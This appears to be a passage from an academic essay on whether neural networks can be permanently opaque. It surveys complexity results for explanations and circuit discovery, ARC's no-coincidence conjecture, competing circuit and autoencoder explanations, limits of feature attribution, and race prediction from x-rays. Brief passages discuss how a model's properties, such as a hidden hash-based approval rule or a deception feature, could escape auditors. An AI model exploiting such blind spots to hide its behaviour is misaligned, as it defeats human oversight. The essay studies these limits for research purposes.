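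The table gives their results for models with yes-or-no inputs. The last row comes from Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, who asked the same kind of question about a whole model.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change this output? | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Does this set of inputs guarantee this output? | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
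| Is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees this output? | NP-complete | tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there one set of at most k inputs that guarantees the output in every case? | tractable | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to that class and is as hard as anything in it. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a single counterexample is enough to confirm quickly that the answer is no. Problems that are complete for Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder still, because they would stay hard even with a machine that answered every NP question instantly.

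A linear model's individual decisions are easy to explain because each input makes a fixed contribution. Suppose a bank approves loans at 6 points, and an applicant meets four criteria worth 5, 3, 2 and 1 points. The first criterion alone leaves her a point short, but the first two guarantee approval. Adding criteria in order of weight until approval is guaranteed always gives the smallest sufficient reason. A neural network has no such order, since the effect of one input can depend on the others, as with income and address in the loan network. Even checking one proposed reason may mean searching all combinations of the remaining inputs for an exception, and finding the smallest reason may mean repeating that search for a huge number of sets of inputs.

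Barceló and colleagues also asked how many of the possible inputs would get a positive output once some values are fixed. Counting them exactly is intractable for both linear models and networks. The count can be approximated efficiently for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for networks.

The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a whole network than for one decision. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the number of candidates. A single decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which nothing can be dropped, but a whole model has only one, which is the list of inputs that ever make a difference. For the loan network, that list is "income and address", which leaves out how the two combine. The global question is therefore easier partly because its answer is less informative.

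Interactions between inputs are enough to make the local question hard. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results. For these models, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem becomes as hard as for general networks once components can combine several inputs, even if the number of inputs per component is capped. It becomes manageable again if few components overlap or if the test of sufficiency is stricter.

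The stricter test assumes the worst value of each open input separately for each component. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two components share one open input. They contribute −2 and 3 if it is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1, so the total is always 1 and the positive output is guaranteed. The stricter test adds the two worst values, −2 and −2, to get −4, and rejects the reason. Because it assumes the worst case, every reason that passes is correct, but some are longer than necessary. In tests on nine benchmarks, they still got much shorter reasons than standard algorithms.

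A looser standard doesn't always make an explanation easier to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier result about decision trees. Finding a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped is tractable if the reason must guarantee the output, but NP-hard if it only has to make the output probable. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report that explanations such as the smallest change that would have got a rejected applicant a loan are also often hard to find and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate.

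### Finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the corresponding questions about neurons. One is whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on a particular input when all the other neurons are removed. Deciding this is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The difficulty remains for shallower networks and for circuits that only need to be nearly as small as possible, since Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient approximation in all five senses they considered. They got similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose deletion changes the output, and for finding a small set that brings about a chosen output when its activations are replaced with those from another input.

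They did not show that any of the hard queries can be approximated, though they left some cases open. They also found several tractable queries. It is easy to list the neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. Testing whether an output stays the same whichever neurons are deleted from a short list of suspects is also feasible, since 20 neurons have only about a million combinations.

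The most useful tractable query is the search for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. An algorithm can find one by listing the neurons and testing what happens when they are deleted from the top. The output is right with no neurons deleted and wrong with all of them deleted, so at some point a single deletion must break it. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that deletion form a quasi-minimal circuit, but hundreds of thousands of them may still do nothing useful.

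In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a toy network with two inputs and six parts to distinguish four grades of minimality. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, and the network combines their outputs with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂.

| Circuit | Grade | What can still be removed |
|---|---|---|
| first five parts | quasi-minimal | several parts, though not the first one on its own |
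| x₂, x₁, x₁ | locally minimal | no single part, but both copies of x₁ together |
| x₁, x₁⊕x₂ | subset-minimal | nothing, though a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| x₂ | cardinally minimal | nothing, and no smaller circuit exists |

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at three parts when one would be enough. Even guaranteeing this weaker result may take a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of parts, or about a trillion tests for a million parts.

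### From worst cases to trained networks

All these theorems concern the worst case. To prove that the smallest change is hard to find, Barceló and colleagues built networks that encode an NP-complete problem about graphs. Any method that quickly found the smallest change for every network would also solve that problem quickly. But nobody trained those networks, and a network trained on loan records need not contain anything like the graph problem. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation.

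The theorems also don't prove that any network is permanently opaque. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some network, but the methods need not all fail on the same one. For any single network and question, there is a fast program that prints the right answer, although someone would have to know the answer to write the program.

In practice, people solve many large instances of NP-complete problems with heuristics, methods that often work but are not guaranteed to. Adolfi and colleagues point out that some circuit queries can be translated into the satisfiability problem, for which good solvers already exist. Learned searches also show some promise. *MechRL* (2026) describes one that found faithful circuits for the twelve behaviours it was trained on, and for further behaviours without a new search.

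Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Different heuristics often give different circuits for the same behaviour, and some of these circuits don't match the network. They suggest that a popular method, which removes one component at a time, does well because it finds quasi-minimal circuits, but disappoints people who expected minimal ones. Their account fits these failures, but so does the simpler explanation that the field is young and its heuristics are still crude, so the failures are only weak evidence about what the best possible method could do.

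The difficulty of finding the smallest explanation may not matter in practice, since an engineer with a correct circuit of twelve neurons has explained the behaviour even if ten would have been enough. The difficulty of checking a circuit is more serious, because one that matches the network on a sample of inputs may not match it on others. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to find circuits in vision networks whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's for every small change to the chosen images. Circuits selected by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes. Such proofs are therefore possible for some trained networks, but these cover only images close to the chosen ones.

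### A network that computes a hash

A cryptographic hash function shows that someone can understand a system well and still be unable to answer some questions about it. The widely used SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 bits by mixing the file's bits in 64 rounds of simple operations. Barceló and colleagues prove that any circuit made of logic gates can be converted quickly into an equivalent neural network. An AND gate, for example, becomes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the function that hidden unit h₂ computes in the loan network. So an engineer could build a network that computes SHA-256 for files of a fixed length and label every neuron with its role.

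She would then understand every step. But if someone gave her a string of 256 bits and asked which file produces it, she could do no better, as far as anyone knows, than try about 10⁷⁷ files. (Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.)

This is an unanswerable question rather than a case of opacity. The engineer can explain why the network gives the output it does for any file, and why running it backwards is so difficult. She lacks a fact about the network, much as a locksmith can understand a combination lock without knowing the combination. Beisbart would probably disagree, because the engineer can't work out how a small change to the file would alter the output without running the network again. But this only means that she can't predict the result of a long calculation. She already knows what the calculation is and why it has no obvious shortcut.

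Unanswerable questions can still be important. Suppose a loan network approves anyone whose application hashes to a particular value. An auditor could explain this rule completely without knowing which applications it would approve, or whether any exist.

The engineer's understanding depends on the labels. If someone rewrote the network so that nobody could recognise the hash in its weights, a short explanation would still exist, and the person who rewrote it would know it, but an inspector could not find it. The network would then have the real opacity that the hardness argument depends on. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, reports that most cryptographers believe some properties of a model can be hidden from any efficient inspector of the finished code.

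Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a hash function by accident, because it improves a network in small steps and a nearly correct hash function is usually no better than a wrong one. Such hidden properties are more of a concern when someone has a reason to hide them. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether a model could produce similar outputs by two quite different mechanisms that no feasible inspection could tell apart. It gives reasons to think this is possible in theory, but notes that a contrived example might interest only theorists.

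### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC hopes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation that a computer can check. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thinks that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of pi's digits turned out to be 3s instead of the expected 10%, he would expect a reason, even if nobody could prove it. Paul Christiano and colleagues had already worked on a related problem in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which the podcast host Filan (2023) describes as an attempt to formalise heuristic mathematical reasoning.

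In 2025 Eric Neyman gave a precise version in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates whose effects can be undone. Each circuit turns one string of 3n bits into another. The coincidence, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

This would be extremely unlikely in a circuit that behaved randomly. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none of them does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 10, the expected number of such outputs is about 1,000, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros all become ones.

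The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a string of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice string makes the program accept, and its length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes the program accept.

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this surprising property has a reasonably short piece of evidence for it, which a program can check quickly. The evidence need not amount to a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. The chance that such a circuit has P is about 37%, rather than the earlier estimate. The program has to accept the circuits of this kind that do have P, so it may also accept some that don't. If it had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent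 to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false.

The conjecture answers only part of the hardness argument. It would guarantee that the advice exists and is easy to check, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. It also doesn't guarantee that people could understand the advice, though ARC doesn't want to rely on people understanding it. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, while ARC is interested in trained networks, whose low error is surprising compared with that of random networks. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense.

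Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture so far. ARC suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by pure chance. The March 2025 post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* considers a slightly weaker version, in which the 99% refers only to random circuits without P. It shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, this version implies much stronger versions of itself. Jacob Hilton of ARC is happy with either form, but says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out not to be rare among random circuits. The blogger awestover, in *refuting NCP*, expects the no-coincidence principle to hold for many compressible systems but not in general.

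ARC has since moved to a more concrete goal. According to its *Competing with sampling*, its work in 2025 centred on estimating networks' behaviour more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. A later overview by an ARC researcher reports a method that does this for the average output of simple networks, when averaged over random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, which someone has to identify and supply as advice. ARC plans to record this structure during training, since it might be hidden in the finished network. One proposal is to describe a network by a series of programs, from a short but slow one, such as its training script, to longer ones that run faster. The researcher calls these ideas half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He says continued failure on simple examples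 would be "a huge red flag".

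## The argument that too many explanations fit

A researcher who finds a short explanation of a network, and checks it, may have found only one of several that would have passed the same checks. This leads to a third argument for permanent opacity:

- Researchers accept an explanation of a network's inner workings because it passes certain tests, such as responding as the network does when someone alters an activation.
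- For many networks, several incompatible explanations pass all the tests.
- Someone who has only the test results cannot tell which of these explanations is right.
- So that person still doesn't know how the network works.

The opacity is permanent only if more than one explanation would still fit after every test anyone could devise. The evidence so far concerns tests now in use.

### Three readings of one hidden unit

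The loan network with nine numbers shows how a surplus can arise. Its hidden unit h₁ takes the value 0, 1 or 2, and h₂ is 1 only for high earners in the centre. Here are three accounts of h₁:

- It counts how many of the two conditions hold (a high income and a central address).
- It registers whether at least one condition holds, and the difference between 1 and 2 means nothing.
- It registers whether exactly one condition holds, and h₂ plays no part in the decision.

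All three explanations fit the activations and give the right verdict for every applicant if the bank cares only whether the risk is above 0.5. A researcher can eliminate the "exactly one" explanation with a swap called an interchange intervention. She runs the network on a high earner in the centre, but replaces h₁ with 1, its value for a high earner outside the centre. If h₁ registered "exactly one" and h₂ did nothing, the risk would now be high, but it falls to 0.017.

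The "count" and "at least one" accounts both fit the result of every such swap if only the verdict matters. They differ once the size of the risk matters too. Giving a low earner in the centre the h₁ value of a high earner there, 2 instead of 1, raises the risk from 0.794 to 0.983, which fits only the "count" account. A stricter test can therefore reduce the number of explanations that fit.

### Counting the explanations of exclusive-or

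In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained tiny networks on logic functions, searched for explanations in two ways, and counted those that fit. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

In one method, the researchers started with circuits, the parts of the network that connect input to output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that still classified all the validation data correctly. They then searched for ways to label the neurons in each remaining circuit as logic gates, so that the labels were consistent with the activations and with one another. They found 85 such circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

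The other way starts with an algorithm. The researchers took two of the 56 ways to build exclusive-or from simpler gates at this depth, and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if every interchange intervention had the predicted effect. They found 159 such matches in all, including at least one for each algorithm.

The median number of explanations rose with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, it went from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the other search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

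These counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues had to leave out the densest circuits in their larger comparison and, in the circuit search, never considered gates spread over several neurons. But they also treat two explanations as incompatible when the same algorithm sits in different neurons, so circuits that differ by one connection count separately. The circuits also only had to classify correctly, the loose standard under which two accounts of h₁ both passed. The figure of 45,543 therefore probably exaggerates how much is in doubt, and the two algorithms that passed every intervention are better evidence for the argument.

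Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had shown that removing a particular group of 18 neurons changes a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary, using similar two-step questions and three small models. For each question, he picked 12 neurons and tried all 4,096 subsets, overwriting the neurons in each subset with their values from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

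The full group usually changed the model's preferred answer. In many of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone (3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third). Such pairs were more common where the model was unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of the results. He also identified the subsets by comparing the scores of two possible answers, and did not check them by having the model generate an answer.

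### Maps that do the work themselves

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map that specifies which activations stand for which step. In larger models they usually assume that the map is linear, so that a step corresponds to certain directions in the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, on five assumptions:

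- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The argument depends mostly on its assumptions about what each layer keeps and what it can produce. Each layer still contains all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's intermediate step from it. When a researcher alters that step, the map can look up a pattern of activity that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The match is perfect under interchange interventions, but only because the map is carrying out the algorithm, just as a long enough codebook can turn any page of random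 letters into a scene from *Hamlet*.

Their experiments did this with real models. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a flexible non-linear map, this algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly, even when the models had random weights and had learned nothing. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, matches with small random networks exceeded 80%. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

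Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their success followed the model's own performance more closely. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the information linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. Their dilemma is that allowing any map lets a researcher confirm any explanation, while insisting on linear maps may miss information that the network stores in some other way, and there is growing evidence that networks sometimes do this.

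Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With more flexible maps, the paper found a spurious pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Two autoencoders, two lists of features

If a model has one true list of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it in the same way should find much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights. The features come in no particular order, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature with one in the other autoencoder, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each feature has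 one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the model's activity from it. They counted a feature as shared if both directions gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on a much smaller model, shared 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

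At least one of the unshared features was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated check found that this description predicted its activity well. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding features reduced it. Autoencoders with an older design agreed more often, so some of the disagreement comes from the method rather than the model.

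Two lists of features can both be accurate. Suppose a model has two neurons with activity (1, 1). One list rebuilds this activity exactly as the sum of a feature (1, 0) and a feature (0, 1), while another also rebuilds it exactly, using a single feature along the diagonal.

Some mathematical conditions rule out such ambiguity for a given list. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), a description that uses at most m features is unique if no feature in any group of 2m can be built from the others. A list with all three directions in the example meets this condition for m = 1 but not for m = 2. Checking the condition is NP-hard for long lists, and according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), little is known about whether autoencoders learn lists that allow unique descriptions.

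Guaranteeing that training finds the right list is even harder. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes that the data arose in a particular way, for example from a few true features at a time. But researchers are still trying to find out whether a model's activity arises that way.

### Scores that cannot tell a rise from a fall

Input attribution has a similar problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a theorem about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output in this case and its average output for some baseline. It is linear if it scores each input separately whenever the model adds up separate functions of its inputs. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and integrated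 gradients, have both properties.

The theorem concerns questions about what would happen if an input changed, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. Take two invented models that give points for income alone, an applicant who earns £40,000, and a baseline of no income:

| Income | Points from model A | Points from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £20,000 | 2 | 6 |
| £40,000 | 4 | 4 |
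| £50,000 | 5 | 3 |

With only one input, completeness fixes that input's score at 4 − 0 = 4 for both models. So nobody could tell from the score that a pay rise would help the applicant under model A but hurt her under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can build such a pair for any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, provided that the models under consideration can have bends like those in model B, as neural networks can. It follows that any rule for guessing the behaviour from the score satisfies

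specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so in the worst case no rule does better than guessing.

Trained networks might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost throughout. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

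To address this, they propose changing the input and running the model again. For a model whose output doesn't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which small changes to ten inputs matter, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, so the method works best for narrow questions.

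The remedy also shows that a limit on one family of techniques isn't a limit on all of them. In the notation R(A, T, E, S), the question about the pay rise is in R if the toolkit T contains only SHAP and integrated gradients, but not if T also includes rerunning the model, because the model still contains information that the scores leave out. A proof of permanent opacity would have to cover every technique, including those that use all the weights.

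*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry overlapping information, as brightness and shape do in the tank photographs, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A single ranking can't correctly describe both a network that relies on brightness and one that relies on shape. But an engineer who has only one of these networks can still find out which cue it uses.

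### Explanations that may all be true

Some of the extra explanations are harmless. If either of two groups of neurons can change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", then it is a fact about the model that either group is enough.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits that look different can share the same mechanism. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, giving D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups of circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The same tests did detect a difference in networks that used two separate rules. However, *Explanation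 Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not interchangeable, so researchers have to check in each case whether different circuits share a mechanism.

Explanations may also differ because they describe a network at different levels of abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation always depends on the level chosen, so a network must have more than one. The Clock and Pizza accounts of modular addition may be compatible in this way. But Méloux and colleagues held the level fixed, so this argument doesn't reconcile the competing explanations they found.

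When rival explanations are at the same level, researchers have an advantage that most sciences lack, because they can set any activation in a network to any value. If two explanations predict different effects from an intervention, researchers can carry it out and reject at least one of them. If the predictions match for every possible intervention, there is probably nothing left to find out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi might disagree, since they think each model has one ideal explanation. A program's purpose is a different case, because in Greif's account the missing fact lies outside the code.

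In a large network, though, nobody can try every intervention, and it may be very hard to find one that distinguishes two rival explanations. Some of the apparent excess of explanations may therefore persist because testing is too difficult, which is the problem behind the hardness argument.

### Letting extra constraints choose

Researchers can also add requirements until one explanation is left. Simplicity is the obvious requirement, but it didn't single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They also doubt that researchers should reject a quite different explanation just because it involves an extra neuron.

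Success on new inputs is a stricter test. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did poorly on names that hadn't appeared in training. Their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose a map that has memorised its examples, even if a less flexible rival would be hard to rule out.

Whether an explanation passes an intervention test depends on which intervention is used. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. When he instead replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they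 held information about any particular city, even though the first test alone suggested that they did.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components vary little between inputs, but also vary little between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also requires circuits to be stable, because swapping in equivalent examples of the same concept can produce a very different circuit.

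A constraint can single out the wrong explanation. If a network stores something non-linearly, a search restricted to linear maps may settle on a parasite feature. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose such assumptions. It lists several that usually go unstated, including that a sparse autoencoder recovers the model's true features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them, and that altering activations doesn't activate a circuit the model wouldn't otherwise have used.

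This reply can leave it unclear whether the chosen constraint is true of the network. Researchers can investigate this by trying their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their two-rule networks. Such tests make a constraint more credible, but a large language model may differ from the networks tested.

### When any explanation that predicts will do

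Many purposes don't require a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could ask only whether an explanation helps people predict or control the network. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. An engineer who wants to change the answer to the riddle can use whichever group of neurons is more convenient.

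This is a good answer for someone who can check the result. It is less helpful when two explanations agree on every tested input but might disagree on an untested one, because the choice between them affects what people should expect.

It is also a poor answer for an auditor who needs to know that something is absent. Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would list all of a model's features, which might let them check that it will never lie. But if a third of the features in one autoencoder appear in none of eight others, failing to find a feature for deception in one list is weak evidence that the model has none. Training more autoencoders helps slowly, and the curve that best fitted Paulo and Belrose's results levels off above zero, which suggests that each new autoencoder would still find some features that the others had missed, at least for the small numbers they tried.

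## Concepts that humans may lack

Even if an auditor had a complete and correct list of a model's features, some of them might stand for properties that nobody can understand. This possibility leads to a fourth argument for permanent opacity:

- A network can learn any pattern that helps with its task, whether or not people have a concept for it.
- Some useful patterns may involve concepts that people are unable to form.
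- Nobody can explain a network by means of a concept they cannot form.
- So a network that relies on such concepts stays opaque to people, whatever XAI techniques they use.

The argument applies even if the explanation is short and easy to find, because a one-line explanation might contain a word that no human could learn to use.

### Alien concepts and Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the set of concepts a machine has and C_H for the set a human interpreter has. If C_H contains everything in C_M, the interpreter can understand all the machine's concepts straight away. Otherwise some concepts are left over, in the set C_M \ C_H. People may come to understand many of these through effort, translation or good explanations. Alien concepts, C_A, are the ones that matter to the machine's computation but that humans cannot come to understand:

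C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H

C_H therefore has to mean the concepts people have now. Ayonrinde and Jaburi introduce it as the concepts "understandable" to the human, but if it meant that, nobody could learn any of the concepts in C_M \ C_H.

They then propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour. They offer both as conjectures, without arguing that either is true, and invite others to prove or refute them. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak version to be true. If it is false, they think researchers in the field should consider working on something else.

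The phrase "explanatory complexity class" has no definition yet. The principle would be trivially true if the class contained only minds that people can understand, and very bold if it contained every possible network. The strong version gives people as much time as they need, plus memory aids and other tools. A concept that took 300 years to learn would therefore not count as alien, but a system that relied on it would stay opaque to everyone alive today.

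### Universal minds and closed minds

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their principle to the physicist David Deutsch's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. The argument is modelled on general-purpose computers, any of which can run the programs of any other, given enough time and memory. If the same is true of minds, a superior intelligence might think faster and remember more than people do, but it could not have an idea that people could never understand.

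The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans may be unable to form some concepts. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys are closed to things that people understand, and McGinn sees no reason to think people are free of such limits. His main candidate for a property that humans cannot grasp is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

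A person could work through a machine's whole program on paper and, like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, still not understand the result, so the analogy with computers doesn't settle the question.

If Deutsch is right, people can eventually learn every concept an AI system uses, and better tools and teaching should keep helping. On McGinn's view, tools and teaching might stop helping with some concepts, even compact ones that other minds find easy. His view doesn't imply that any current network has such concepts, and networks trained on human writing may mostly learn ideas that humans can understand. Under either view, researchers could spend years failing to understand a feature, so one that baffles them today is not much evidence for either.

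### Predicting race from x-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, treating race as a social category rather than a biological one. Radiologists widely believe that they can hardly ever identify a patient's race from such images, so this well-known case seems at first to involve a concept that people lack.

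The networks did it very well, as measured by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. They also did well on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

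Gichoya and colleagues then looked for familiar properties that might explain this, by testing how well each one predicted race without the image:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest x-ray image | above 0.95 |

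Bone density was another possible explanation, since earlier studies had found it higher on average in Black patients. Dense bone shows up bright, so the researchers clipped the brightest pixels. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one dataset and 0.945 in another.

They also degraded the images, using a filter to separate the coarse variation, which carries large shapes, from the fine variation, which carries edges and texture. Networks trained only on the coarse part did well until the images were badly blurred, and those trained only on the fine part did well even when no anatomy was visible. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that the radiologists could not tell that some of these pictures were x-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even 16 pixels gave better results than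 chance.

The information was also not confined to one part of the image. In the preprint, blanking out any ninth of the image left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one ninth of the image had AUCs between 0.60, for the bottom centre, and 0.88, for the top centre.

The danger is that a diagnostic network may use information about patients' race without anyone noticing. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race, and left the other layers unchanged. The modified network predicted race with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. This shows that the original network contained information about race, but not that it used that information to make diagnoses.

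These experiments rule out several simple explanations, but they don't show that the networks had a concept that radiologists lack. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of these and other properties might be partly responsible. A rough calculation shows how effective such a combination could be. Suppose an image contains 700 independent cues, each following a bell curve whose average differs between two groups by a tenth of a standard deviation. Any one cue gives an AUC of about 0.53, which a researcher would probably dismiss, but all 700 together give 0.97. A radiologist might be able to understand each cue, such as the sharpness of a rib's edge, and the only difficulty would be the number of cues. The argument from incompressibility would then apply.

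It also matters that people can't see the fine variation, but people can conceive of things they can't see. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, for example, but physicists understand it well because instruments can detect it.

Later work has explained part of the effect in familiar terms. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were weaker, generalized poorly to other institutions, and seemed to rely on known differences between the groups of patients.

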